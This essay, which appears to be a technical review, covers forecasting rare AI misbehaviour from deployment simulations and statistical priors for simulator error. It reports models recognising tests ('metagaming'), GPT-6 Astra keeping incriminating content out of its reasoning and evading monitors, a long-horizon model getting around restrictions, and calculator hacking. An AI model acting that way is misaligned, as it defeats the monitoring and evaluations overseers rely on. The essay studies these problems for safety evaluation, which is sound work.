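The rarest behaviour with a published forecast and live rate was extremism in GPT-5.2. The forecast was 1.3 in 100,000, about 1.6 times the live rate of 0.8 in 100,000 (about 1 in 125,000). That live rate corresponds to about two cases in roughly 200,000 conversations, which is too few to measure the forecast's error precisely. For GPT-5.4, the rarest behaviour occurred in about 1 in 45,000 replies, or around 15 cases in about 700,000 live conversations.

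OpenAI states that these experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The median error of 1.5 doesn't show how accurate the simulation is for a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, 50 times below that limit. A larger simulation could produce such failures, but nobody could check the accuracy of its rate until enough live conversations had accumulated.

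Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. They calculated this threshold by assuming that their automated search finds every new kind that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour at the threshold rate would be expected 20 times in that sample, and the probability of it occurring fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there are at most ten new kinds, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. The search of live conversations found none, which is consistent with the prediction if the search is as sensitive as assumed.

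The evidence for the simulation's sensitivity comes from one example. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later search of simulated replies found it. Williams and colleagues consider this limited evidence because the behaviour was relatively common.

### Why calculator hacking went wrong

For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Sampling error can't explain this gap. If there were about 200,000 simulated replies, about three of them contained calculator hacking, while the live rate would have produced about 70.

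As in the other badly forecast categories, most of this error appears to have come from the replay environment. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live service, and report that they have since fixed this.

What users ask also changes over time. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI also changed system prompts during these periods. Using only the latest conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

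A later test suggests that the environment has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 for harmful content when the company replayed live GPT-5.5 conversations with the same model. That figure excludes error from changes in what users ask, so it doesn't measure forecast accuracy. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. A developer that keeps improving its simulator can lose the track record that outsiders would use to judge how far to trust the simulator.

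To reduce the effect of remaining errors, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, with a simulation of GPT-5.5 instead of with live GPT-5.5 rates. An error that multiplies both simulated rates by the same factor cancels out in their ratio. The comparison predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health than GPT-5.5. These predictions rely on the assumption that the simulator distorts both models' rates equally.

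### From past errors to a discrepancy distribution

An analyst can turn this record into a distribution for the discrepancy, the term that stands for simulator error. Let e be the natural logarithm of the live rate divided by the forecast, so that e is zero for a perfect forecast. Suppose e has a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation s. Half of all values then lie within 0.674 · s of zero. A median error factor of 1.5 gives

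0.674 · s = ln 1.5 = 0.405, so s ≈ 0.60

In this model, about 95% of live rates should be within a factor of 3.2 of the forecast. A tenfold error (natural logarithm 2.30) is 3.8 standard deviations from zero, so an error that large should occur about once in 7,800 forecasts, yet the 60 forecasts include a 21-fold error.

A distribution with heavier tails fits better. Student's t distribution looks like a normal distribution in the middle, but large values are much more likely, especially when the parameter known as its degrees of freedom is small. With 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.53, it has the same median error:

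| Error larger than a factor of | Normal | Student's t | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 8 | 3 of 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 44 | 1 of 20 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 91 | 1 of 20 |

The 3 degrees of freedom are only an illustration. One very large error can rule out the normal distribution, but it isn't enough to determine how heavy the tail should be.

Both distributions are also symmetric, but the errors were not. Williams and colleagues give exact figures for 38 forecasts, and the ten that were off by more than a factor of two were all underestimates. If overestimates and underestimates of that size were equally likely and independent, all ten would be underestimates about once in 1,000 times. The errors aren't independent, since all the forecasts came from similar software, but an analyst would still have good reason to move the centre of the distribution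 above zero or make its upper tail heavier. At the median, GPT-5.4's live rates were about 1.2 times the forecast.

The value of 0.60 includes some sampling error as well. The GPT-5.6 system card gives a formula for it. If the simulation produced k₁ cases and the live sample k₂, the standard deviation of e from sampling alone is about

√(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

With 25 simulated and 85 live cases, which are fairly typical numbers for GPT-5.4, sampling error in the log ratio of the two rates has a standard deviation of 0.23. Subtracting its variance from that of the total error, which has a standard deviation of 0.60, leaves a standard deviation of about 0.56 for the simulator's own error. For a category with 2 simulated and 14 live cases, sampling error alone would make the two rates differ by more than a factor of 3.5 about a tenth of the time.

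An analyst must decide whether this distribution of errors applies to the failure in question before using it to set the width of a prior. The errors come from one company's chat product and from behaviours more common than about 1 in 125,000. The simulator could be much less accurate for rarer behaviours.

### Simulations from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private conversations. The simulation picked the better of two models in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

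Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts were off by roughly a factor of 3 on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. If the natural logs of the errors were normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation would be about 1.2, twice the value for recent private data. The 100,000 WildChat conversations can't be used to measure rates below 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to a single case.

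GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at close to its live rate, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new failure if they contain ordinary requests that trigger it.

The simulations were much less useful for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. In six such categories, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than in the others. That is hard to reconcile with an overall average error of 3 unless the two figures use different kinds of average, and a few very large errors may account for most of the 37-fold difference. The sampled conversations were also short. About two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a greeting.

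Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model believed.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies. For 11 models, the ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common failures may predict serious ones, or that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common failures. In the second case, the agreement would be little evidence about the tail.

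### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that can tell a simulation from real use may behave better in the simulation, which would make every forecast too low. Williams and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 could tell the difference. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test, and they searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test and for "metagaming", their term for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

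| Measure | Live conversations | Simulated conversations | Conventional safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | about 100% |
| States that it is in a safety test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

The simulated conversations looked no more like tests than the live ones, but in this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a forecast, an older model has written the earlier replies, and the new model might notice the change of style. The GPT-5.4 forecast covers that situation for one measure, how often the model states that it is in a test. GPT-5.4 did so in 2.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies and 2.2 of every 100,000 live ones, so there was no sign of a problem. A model could still recognise a simulation without mentioning it in its reasoning.

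OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of over 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. If the graders relied on the reasoning, some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that they no longer catch. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so its behaviour probably did improve, but it is uncertain by how much.

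### Simulated tools for programming agents

A programming agent may call hundreds of tools that read or change files, websites and other systems. The simulation can't recreate all of these systems as they were, and letting an unreleased model act on the live ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model generate the tools' responses.

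The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents based on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 continuing them. To make the simulated tool responses realistic, the model that generated them could consult the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Another model then compared a real ending with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the responses were generated without these aids and 49.5% when they were generated with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

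This result is impressive, but it tests the bulk of the distribution. Suppose 1% of real tasks end in an incident, the simulator never produces one, and everything else matches exactly. Even a perfect judge could tell real endings from simulated ones only when an incident appeared. The judge would pick the real ending 50.5% of the time, so the simulator's win rate would still be 49.5%.

Comparing rates is more informative. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, OpenAI reported that the rates of misalignment were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This supports using the simulated tools for the behaviours tracked, at the rates measured. It doesn't test a forecast for a new model, which may use the tools in ways the old one didn't.

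### A failure that existing evaluations missed

OpenAI encountered such a change with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) disclosed that the model had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it.

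OpenAI had limited and monitored the model's use, so staff noticed the problem and paused access. They built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions. They then restored limited access.

It is unclear from the account whether a deployment simulation was among the evaluations that missed the behaviour, so it isn't a direct test of the method. But it shows how a simulation could fail. Continuing an old conversation with a single reply would not reveal what a model does after hours of obstacles, and old logs contain few of the tasks that people would give only to a more persistent model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness when a model gains substantially new abilities.

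The discrepancy distribution can't account for missed failure modes either, because it describes errors in the rates of behaviours that OpenAI was already tracking. A missed failure mode has no forecast to compare with the live rate, so it doesn't affect the median of 1.5 or the standard deviation of 0.60.

OpenAI also used replays to test its new safeguards. It restarted a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. This is useful evidence about known incidents, although the model doesn't always repeat what it did the first time.

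### Pricing insurance from simulated rates

Insurers have a practical use for simulated failure rates because they have few past claims involving AI agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a premium that starts from the expected loss:

expected loss = cost per incident × probability per use × amount of use

Until claims data exist, the probability of an incident would come from performance evaluations, which the paper describes as simulations of real-world deployments. Deliberate attacks on the system would show how costly an incident could be. The full formula then adjusts for the system's safeguards, the industry it works in, the risk of many claims at once, and the insurer's profit margin. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a commercial interest in the market, but the reasoning is sensible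 because a simulation can test the customer's current system, while claims data describe an average of older ones.

The premium is proportional to the probability, so any error in the simulated rate causes the same proportional error in the premium. Suppose an insurer had used OpenAI's forecasts to sell 20 policies, one for each GPT-5.4 category, priced so that each had the same expected loss according to the simulation. Actual losses would have been about 2.4 times the expected total. Calculator hacking alone would account for about two thirds of the excess, so the median error of 1.5 is a poor guide to the insurer's losses.

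Diversification would help insurers less than usual. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and regard correlated losses as the greatest uncertainty in pricing. Simulator error can cause correlated losses. If a simulator underestimates how often a widely used model fails, every policy on that model is underpriced, and selling more of them increases the loss.

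## Allowing for unknown simulator error in the prior

OpenAI could measure its simulator's errors because the behaviours it tracked were common enough to count after release. When a failure is too rare to count, the analyst has to judge how wrong the simulator might be and include that judgement in the prior. Engineers have long faced this problem with simulators of waves, epidemics and factories, and many of their methods derive from one statistical model.

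### Kennedy and O'Hagan's model

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to combine real measurements with a simulator that is known to be imperfect. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020), a review of simulators with random output, writes the model as

y_F(x) = y_S(x, u) + δ(x) + ε

Here y_F(x) is a field measurement under conditions x, and y_S is the simulator's output. The settings u are quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as how easily a virus spreads. The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between reality and the simulator's output, and ε is measurement error. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave δ a Gaussian process prior, which assumes that the simulator makes similar errors under similar conditions. The measurements then update u and δ together. *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) explains that u drops out if developers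 have already tuned the simulator on separate experiments, so reality equals the simulator's output plus the discrepancy.

The discrepancy term mainly improves the stated uncertainty. The review tests it on an ocean simulator, using artificial measurements with a known discrepancy added. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, which includes the term, and three methods that assume no discrepancy all had typical errors between 9.1 and 9.2. But on a score that also penalises overconfidence, where higher is better, Kennedy and O'Hagan's method got about −2.3 and the others between −2.5 and −2.7.

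Statisticians objected from the start that the data can't separate u from δ. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) traces the objection to the published discussion of the 2001 paper. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, state its strongest form, which is that without constraints on the discrepancy, one can always construct a δ that makes any value of u fit reality exactly. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, note that the method can give unreasonable values of u and still predict the physical response fairly reliably. This is possible because the measurements constrain the sum of simulator and discrepancy, even when they don't determine how much each contributes. For rare events, however, the analyst needs the sum in a region without measurements.

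In an Ebola study that the review describes, researchers fitted an epidemic simulator to the first 20 weeks of reported cases and estimated a discrepancy of almost zero. When they added data up to week 42, they found that the simulator kept predicting infections after the real epidemic had died out, so its good match to the early weeks was not evidence that it would be accurate later.

### A discrepancy for rates and tail quantiles

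For a failure rate, it makes sense to put the discrepancy on the logarithm, because simulator errors tend to be factors:

log p_real = log p_sim + δ, where δ has mean 0 and standard deviation s(p_sim)

The spread should widen as events get rarer. One simple choice starts from s₀, the spread at the rarest rate p₀ where anyone has measured the simulator's accuracy, and adds a fixed amount c for each further tenfold step:

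s(p) = s₀ + c · log₁₀(p₀/p)

OpenAI's measured errors suggest an s₀ of about 0.6 at 1 in 100,000. If c is 0.3, s rises to 1.2 at 1 in 10 million, and the range that holds 95% of real rates widens from a factor of 3.2 either way to a factor of 10.5. The value of c is a judgement, since by definition nobody has measured accuracy beyond p₀.

Even a prior that widens further into the tail may widen too slowly. Suppose the simulator has an exponential tail and the real tail has a shape parameter ξ of 0.1, with the same scale and the same rate at the threshold. At the level exceeded by 1 in 10 simulated excesses, the real rate is 1.26 times the simulated rate. It is 2.3 times the simulated rate at the 1-in-100 level and 5.2 times at the 1-in-1,000 level. The logarithm of this ratio grows by more at each step.

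An analyst who builds the prior from tail quantiles can put the discrepancy on the log of each quantile instead. Far out in a heavy tail, the simulated level x_sim(p) is approximately C · p^(−ξ). Let the discrepancy be a straight line in log(1/p), with intercept a and slope b. Then

log x_real(p) = log C + a + (ξ + b) · log(1/p)

The intercept a is a proportional error that leaves the shape unchanged, but the slope b changes the shape from the simulator's ξ to ξ + b. The discrepancy and ξ are hard to separate because real excesses carry information only about this sum, and simulator runs carry information only about ξ. Without real tail data, the posterior for b is the same as its prior.

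A few real excesses barely reduce the uncertainty in b. Suppose the simulator's ξ is 0.3 and the prior for b has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 real excesses, the large-sample standard error of the real shape is 0.13, and combining this estimate with the prior reduces the standard deviation of b to about 0.08. With ten excesses, it falls only to 0.097. When the estimate is extrapolated three tenfold steps beyond the data, an error of 0.1 in b doubles or halves the estimated level.

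Li and Xiong make the settings identifiable by fixing the average discrepancy over chosen ranges of conditions in advance, at zero if the analyst has no better value. They report accurate predictions of how mirrors for chip manufacturing respond to temperatures far beyond those used for fitting, which they could check against existing high-temperature measurements. For a tail, the obvious equivalent is to set b to zero, but that assumes the simulator has the right shape, which is in doubt.

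### A discrepancy for random simulators

Kennedy and O'Hagan designed their model for simulators that give the same output every time. When both simulator and reality are random, the discrepancy is a difference between two distributions. Plumlee and Lam (2017), in *An Uncertainty Quantification Method for Inexact Simulation Models*, sort outcomes into categories and define the discrepancy for category i as a ratio:

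δ(i) = π_real(i) / π_sim(i)

If the simulator is perfect, the ratio δ(i) is 1 in every category. The ratios can't be negative, and the corrected probabilities π_sim(i) · δ(i) must add up to 1. The suggested prior is a multivariate normal distribution centred on 1 and restricted to ratios that meet these constraints. It includes correlations between the ratios, so an error found under one set of conditions shifts the estimates for similar conditions and outcomes.

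Plumlee and Lam tried this on a call centre with between five and nine staff. They had real waiting times only for six, seven and eight staff, and 250 simulator runs for each staffing level. With five staff, the simulator gave average waits of over three minutes about 15% of the time. After allowing for the errors at the other levels, they concluded that the true figure could lie between about 1% and 30%. This range represents the uncertainty better than the simulator's single figure, but its width also shows how much less informative the data are just one staff member below the observed levels.

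As real data accumulate, the number of simulator runs and the choice of prior provably stop mattering. For rare incidents, this takes enough real sessions to contain a good number of them, and an analyst with that much data would not need a simulator.

A normal prior on the ratio also suits common outcomes better than rare ones. In the call-centre example, its standard deviation is about 1.4 before the restrictions apply, so OpenAI's worst error, a live rate 21 times the forecast, would be 14 standard deviations from the mean. A prior on the log of the ratio handles large factors better. Neither prior can represent a failure mode that the simulator misses, because if π_sim(i) is zero, no ratio can make the real probability positive. Plumlee and Lam's theorem explicitly assumes that every simulated probability is above zero.

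### Waves in the North Sea

In *Uncertainty quantification in estimation of extreme environments*, Jones, Hansen and colleagues (2018) combined a simulator, a discrepancy model and a tail model in one analysis to estimate the distribution of the highest significant wave height in 100 years at a site about 220 km off Jutland, Denmark.

They first trained an emulator of a physical model that reconstructs waves from wind records. They then compared the emulator's output with 4,615 measurements of storm peaks from seven offshore platforms, and fitted a discrepancy that depends on conditions such as wind speed and direction. Finally, they fitted a GPD to the wind speeds of the worst storms, generated extreme winds from it, and converted these to wave heights with the emulator and the discrepancy. They did this once with 37 years of reconstructed winds and once with the most extreme winds from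 1,200 years of a climate model.

| Method | Median from 37 years | Median from 1,200 years |
|---|---|---|
| GPD fitted directly to simulated waves | 11.0 m | 11.0 m |
| Extreme winds and emulator | 12.1 m | 11.4 m |
| Extreme winds, emulator and discrepancy | 11.8 m | 11.6 m |

A GPD fitted to the site's own measurements, which cover about 16 years, gave a median of 11.3 m and a 95% interval at least as wide as 9.7 to 14 m. With the discrepancy included, the intervals were only slightly narrower.

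Adding the discrepancy reduced the gap between the two wind sources from 0.7 m to 0.2 m. Both versions learned the discrepancy from the same wave measurements, which makes the reduction less impressive. The paper is also inconsistent about how the correction changed the estimate from the 37-year winds. The medians imply a drop of 0.3 m, but another passage describes a rise of about 0.4 m.

The larger problem is that most of the measured storms are ordinary. To correct for simulator error in a 100-year storm, the researchers had to extend the fitted relationship between wind speed and error beyond most of the data. They acknowledge that the emulator could be improved considerably in the worst storms, and suggest training it on winds stronger than any on record. That would make the emulator match the physical model more closely, but it wouldn't provide measurements of real waves to check the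 model against.

### Discounting the simulated data

A developer of an AI system may have less evidence than the wave researchers, perhaps only a simulated rate and a record without incidents. Suppose ten million simulated sessions produced 100 incidents, a rate of 10 per million.

The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000 for reusing old clinical trials, reduces the influence of earlier data by raising their likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

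prior(p) ∝ L_sim(p)^a · π₀(p)

Here L_sim is the likelihood of the simulated data and π₀ is a baseline prior. The simulated data have no influence when a is 0, and each simulated session counts as a real one when a is 1. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the posterior for an event rate with a beta baseline, in which the numbers of simulated events and non-events are both multiplied by a. Halving the simulated crash counts in the emergency-braking study would have been a power prior with a = 0.5.

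For rare incidents, a gamma distribution is a convenient approximation. With a negligible baseline, a power of a gives a gamma prior with shape k = 100a and a mean of 10 per million, whatever the value of a. After x incidents in n real sessions, the posterior mean is

(k + x) / (100,000 · k + n)

Now suppose the developer runs 200,000 real sessions without an incident.

| Power a | Shape k | Prior median, per million | Posterior mean, per million |
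|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The system appears safer the less the developer trusts the simulator, because the posterior mean is a weighted average of the simulated rate and the observed rate, which is zero here. Discounting the simulator shifts weight to the observed rate and so lowers the estimate.

The prior medians reflect the same effect. Widening a gamma prior while keeping its mean at 10 per million means balancing a small chance of high rates with a large chance of rates near zero, which lowers the median. The clean sessions then rule out the high rates, leaving those near zero.

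Some of this fall is justified. The simulator predicted two incidents in 200,000 sessions and none occurred, which is mild evidence that it overestimates the rate. But with shape 0.2, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 4.7 per million, less than a third of the 15 per million that the rule of three gives for the same sessions. The heavily discounted prior therefore leads to a stronger claim of safety than the real data alone support. A more substantial baseline prevents this. If the baseline is flat between 0 and 1, the posterior mean at a = 0.002 is 5.5 per million instead of 0.9.

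When the real record is worse than the simulation, discounting the simulation moves the estimate toward the observed rate, as users expect. With 10 incidents in 200,000 sessions (50 per million), the posterior mean rises from 10.8 per million at shape 100 to 36.7 at shape 1 and 46.4 at shape 0.2.

### Choosing the power

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the power that gives the best predictions on average. If the earlier data contain N₀ observations, the model has d parameters, and D is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one per observation, the best power is

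a* = d / (2 · N₀ · D + d)

The earlier data can count for at most d/(2D) observations (a* · N₀), however large N₀ becomes. This limit reflects the fact that more simulator runs don't reduce simulator tail error. For a single incident rate, d = 1. If the real rate is twice the simulated 1 in 100,000, the limit is about 163,000 simulated sessions, which contain 1.6 incidents on average. If the real rate is ten times the simulated one, the limit is about 7,500 sessions, or 0.07 incidents. The derivation assumes large samples, so figures below one incident are rough.

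An analyst can't apply the formula directly, because D depends on the real rate, but can still use it to judge whether a proposed power is reasonable. Reznik shows that doubling the best power reduces predictive accuracy only slightly, so a rough guess at the simulator's error may be enough. But the formula minimises an average prediction error that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so it doesn't protect against the optimism that a clean record produces.

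Another option is to treat the power a as unknown and learn it from the data. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, the normalized power prior, among several methods that borrow less when old and new data disagree. In the worked case, it would move the estimate in the wrong direction. The probability of 200,000 clean sessions is 0.14 with shape 100, 0.33 with shape 1 and 0.62 with shape 0.2, so a clean record favours small powers, which also give the lowest estimates.

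### A heavy-tailed discrepancy

Instead of discounting the simulated data, an analyst can keep the simulated rate as the centre and allow for occasional large errors:

log p_real = log p_sim + s · T

Here T follows a Student's t distribution. An example prior uses the scale of 0.53 and 3 degrees of freedom that roughly fitted OpenAI's errors, and caps the real rate at 1. Half of its probability lies within a factor of 1.5 of the simulated rate.

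The prior mean, however, is about 60 per million, six times the simulated rate. With a normal discrepancy of standard deviation 0.60, it would be 12 per million. About three quarters of the 60 per million comes from real rates above 1 in 1,000, which have a combined probability of only about 1 in 600. Without the cap, the mean would be infinite. The mean is a poor summary of a prior with a heavy-tailed discrepancy, because it depends on a part of the distribution that nobody has any evidence about.

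Real sessions quickly reduce this dependence. After 1,000 clean sessions, the mean is 14 per million with the t distribution and 12 with the normal. After 200,000, the t distribution gives the lower mean, 6.2 compared with 6.9. Its lower tail is also heavy, so it gives more weight to real rates far below the simulated one, and a clean record makes those rates more likely. Making only the upper tail heavy, as the one-sided errors in OpenAI's forecasts suggest, would reduce this effect.

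### A mixture with a sceptical prior

A mixture states the doubt separately. It gives weight 1 − w to a prior based on the simulator and weight w to a sceptical prior:

prior(p) = (1 − w) · π_sim(p) + w · π_doubt(p)

Let m_sim and m_doubt be the probabilities of the real data under the two components. After the data, the weight of the doubt becomes

w′ = w · m_doubt / [w · m_doubt + (1 − w) · m_sim]

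Suppose the prior in the worked case gives 90% weight to the simulator's gamma prior with shape 100 and 10% to a second component, a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 sessions without a failure, the second component's weight falls to 4%, because a system with that failure rate has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 sessions without one. The posterior mean is still about 49 per million, of which 40 come from the second component. After 10,000 sessions without a failure, that component's weight is close to zero and the posterior mean is about 10 per million.

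A smaller simulator error takes more clean sessions to rule out. If the prior puts 10% weight on a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the posterior mean after 10,000 clean sessions is still about 14 per million, because a system with that rate has a 37% chance of producing that clean record.

The table compares all the priors. Every figure in it is a mean rate per million sessions. The prior in the bottom row spreads the 10% doubt evenly over the logarithm of the rate, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

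| Prior | No real data | 1,000 clean | 10,000 clean | 200,000 clean | 3 incidents in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, shape 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Gamma, shape 1 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 36 |
| Gamma, shape 0.2 | 10 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 107 |
| Normal discrepancy | 12 | 12 | 11 | 6.9 | 31 |
| Student's t discrepancy | 60 | 14 | 12 | 6.2 | 156 |
| 10% doubt at 1 in 10,000 | 19 | 18 | 14 | 9.8 | 98 |
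| 10% doubt at 1 in 1,000 | 109 | 49 | 10 | 9.8 | 850 |
| 10% doubt, spread out | 154 | 24 | 11 | 9.8 | 292 |

In the last column, the observed rate is 300 per million. The estimate from the prior with shape 100 barely moves, which would be a serious error, while the estimate from the spread-out mixture moves almost all the way to the observed rate. A mixture with its doubt concentrated on one rate can only pull the estimate towards that rate, so it overshoots or undershoots. The spread-out mixture is therefore the most sensible default in this example, because its estimate stays close to the simulator's when there are no incidents and moves far from it after three.

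The sceptical component will barely affect the estimate unless it puts substantial probability on incident rates that the real data can't exclude. Chen and colleagues describe a standard mixture for clinical trials, which combines a prior from earlier studies with a vague one. For an incident rate, a vague prior might be flat between 0 and 1. But that prior puts 99% of its probability on rates above 1 in 100, which even 1,000 sessions without an incident rule out. If the vague prior had 10% of the weight in the mixture, it would add only about 0.1 per million to the estimate after those sessions.

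The calculation also assumes that the real sessions could have revealed the failure. If the concern is that the simulator missed a failure mode that occurs only in week-long tasks, 10,000 short sessions are no evidence against it. The weight on that possibility should stay at 10%, so the estimate should still include the full 10% of the sceptical rate.

No formula gives w, but a developer could base it on how often earlier simulations missed a failure mode altogether. Paired trials can provide more direct evidence about the size of the discrepancy.

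### Checking for conflict between prior and data

If the real data are very surprising under the prior, something is wrong with the prior or the model. Chen and colleagues warn that using old data despite such a conflict can bias the results and cause too many false positives. The usual check is to calculate the probability, under the prior, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one.

For the prior with shape 100, the table gives the number of incidents that would have a probability below 5% and the chance of reaching that number if the simulated rate is too low.

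| Real sessions | Incidents needed for a conflict | Chance if real rate is 3 times higher | Chance if real rate is 10 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 4% | 26% |
| 200,000 | 6 | 55% | over 99.9% |

With 10,000 sessions, the check would miss a tenfold error about three times out of four. A clean record is also weak evidence that the simulator is right. It has a 90% probability if the simulator is right and a 37% probability if the real rate is ten times higher, so it shifts the odds towards the simulator by a factor of only about 2.5.

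A wider prior is even harder to contradict. With 200,000 sessions, it takes 8 incidents to conflict with a prior of shape 1 and 12 to conflict with one of shape 0.2. The chance of detecting a threefold error falls from 55% to 26% for shape 1 and 2% for shape 0.2. An analyst who widens the prior therefore learns very little when it passes the check.

Tail quantiles allow a check even without incidents. The review of stochastic simulators describes history matching, which rejects simulator settings if

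|measured − simulated| / √(v_sim + v_disc + v_meas) ≥ 3

The three variances represent uncertainty in the simulator's output, the discrepancy and the measurement. The limit is 3 because at least 95% of any distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean. If no settings pass, either the discrepancy variance is too small or the simulator is unsuitable.

In the earlier example, the simulated 1-in-1,000 level was 35 and the real estimate was 45. Without an allowance for simulator tail error, the ratio is 3.4 and the simulator fails this check. An allowance of 5 lowers the ratio to 1.7, and the simulator passes. The check therefore tests whether the allowance is large enough at a level where real data exist, but not at the 1-in-a-million level, where the prior has the most influence.

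### Reporting a range of priors

When the data can't settle which prior is right, an analyst can report how the answer changes across many priors. Berger and Sellke did this for hypothesis tests in 1987, in a study summarised in *Bayesian Learning* (Hsu, Jeng and colleagues, 2021). They took a result that is just significant at the 5% level and started from even odds that the tested hypothesis was true. Given the result, the probability that the hypothesis was true was at least 13% under every possible prior for the alternative, and at least 32% under every normal prior centred on the tested value. A reader could draw a conclusion from these limits without accepting any particular prior.

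The same approach works for a doubtful simulator. Keep the prior with shape 100 as the main component, fix the weight of the doubt, and look for the sceptical prior that gives the highest posterior mean. The worst case always puts the whole doubt on a single rate, because spreading it out averages in rates that raise the estimate less. With few sessions, the worst rate is close to 1/n, where n is the number of clean sessions. Higher rates would probably have caused an incident already, and lower ones add less to the mean. These are the highest possible posterior means, per million sessions:

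| Weight of the doubt | 1,000 clean sessions | 10,000 clean sessions | 100,000 clean sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 49 | 14 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 290 | 38 | 12.7 |

In the worked case, the first 10% doubt was therefore close to the worst possible at 1,000 sessions, and the second was close to the worst possible at 10,000. The table covers only doubts that the real sessions could have tested, so doubts about conditions missing from those sessions need a separate allowance.

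An analyst can also report how much doubt about the simulator would change a decision. Suppose a developer will release the system only if the estimated rate is below 20 per million. After 1,000 clean sessions, about 3% doubt is enough to block the release if it is placed where it raises the estimate most. After 10,000, it takes about 23%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulator has missed something could accept the release after 10,000 sessions but not after 1,000, without having to say how bad the missed failure might be.

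## Using real trials to correct or bound a simulated failure rate

Real trials can measure a simulator's error, whereas a prior can only allow for it. The most direct way to measure it is to run the same cases in the simulator and in reality, then correct the simulated rate by the average difference. This can save many real tests when incidents occur in a few per cent of trials, but it saves almost none when they are rare.

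### Paired trials

In a paired trial, the tester runs the same case once in the simulator and once in reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves the same red box from the same starting position in both.

Let p̂_sim be the incident rate in m separate simulated runs. For each of n pairs, let d be the real outcome minus the simulated one, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. The corrected estimate is

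p̂ = p̂_sim + (1/n) · Σ d_i

On average this equals the real rate, however bad the simulator is, provided that the tester picks the pairs at random from the cases the system will face. Its variance is

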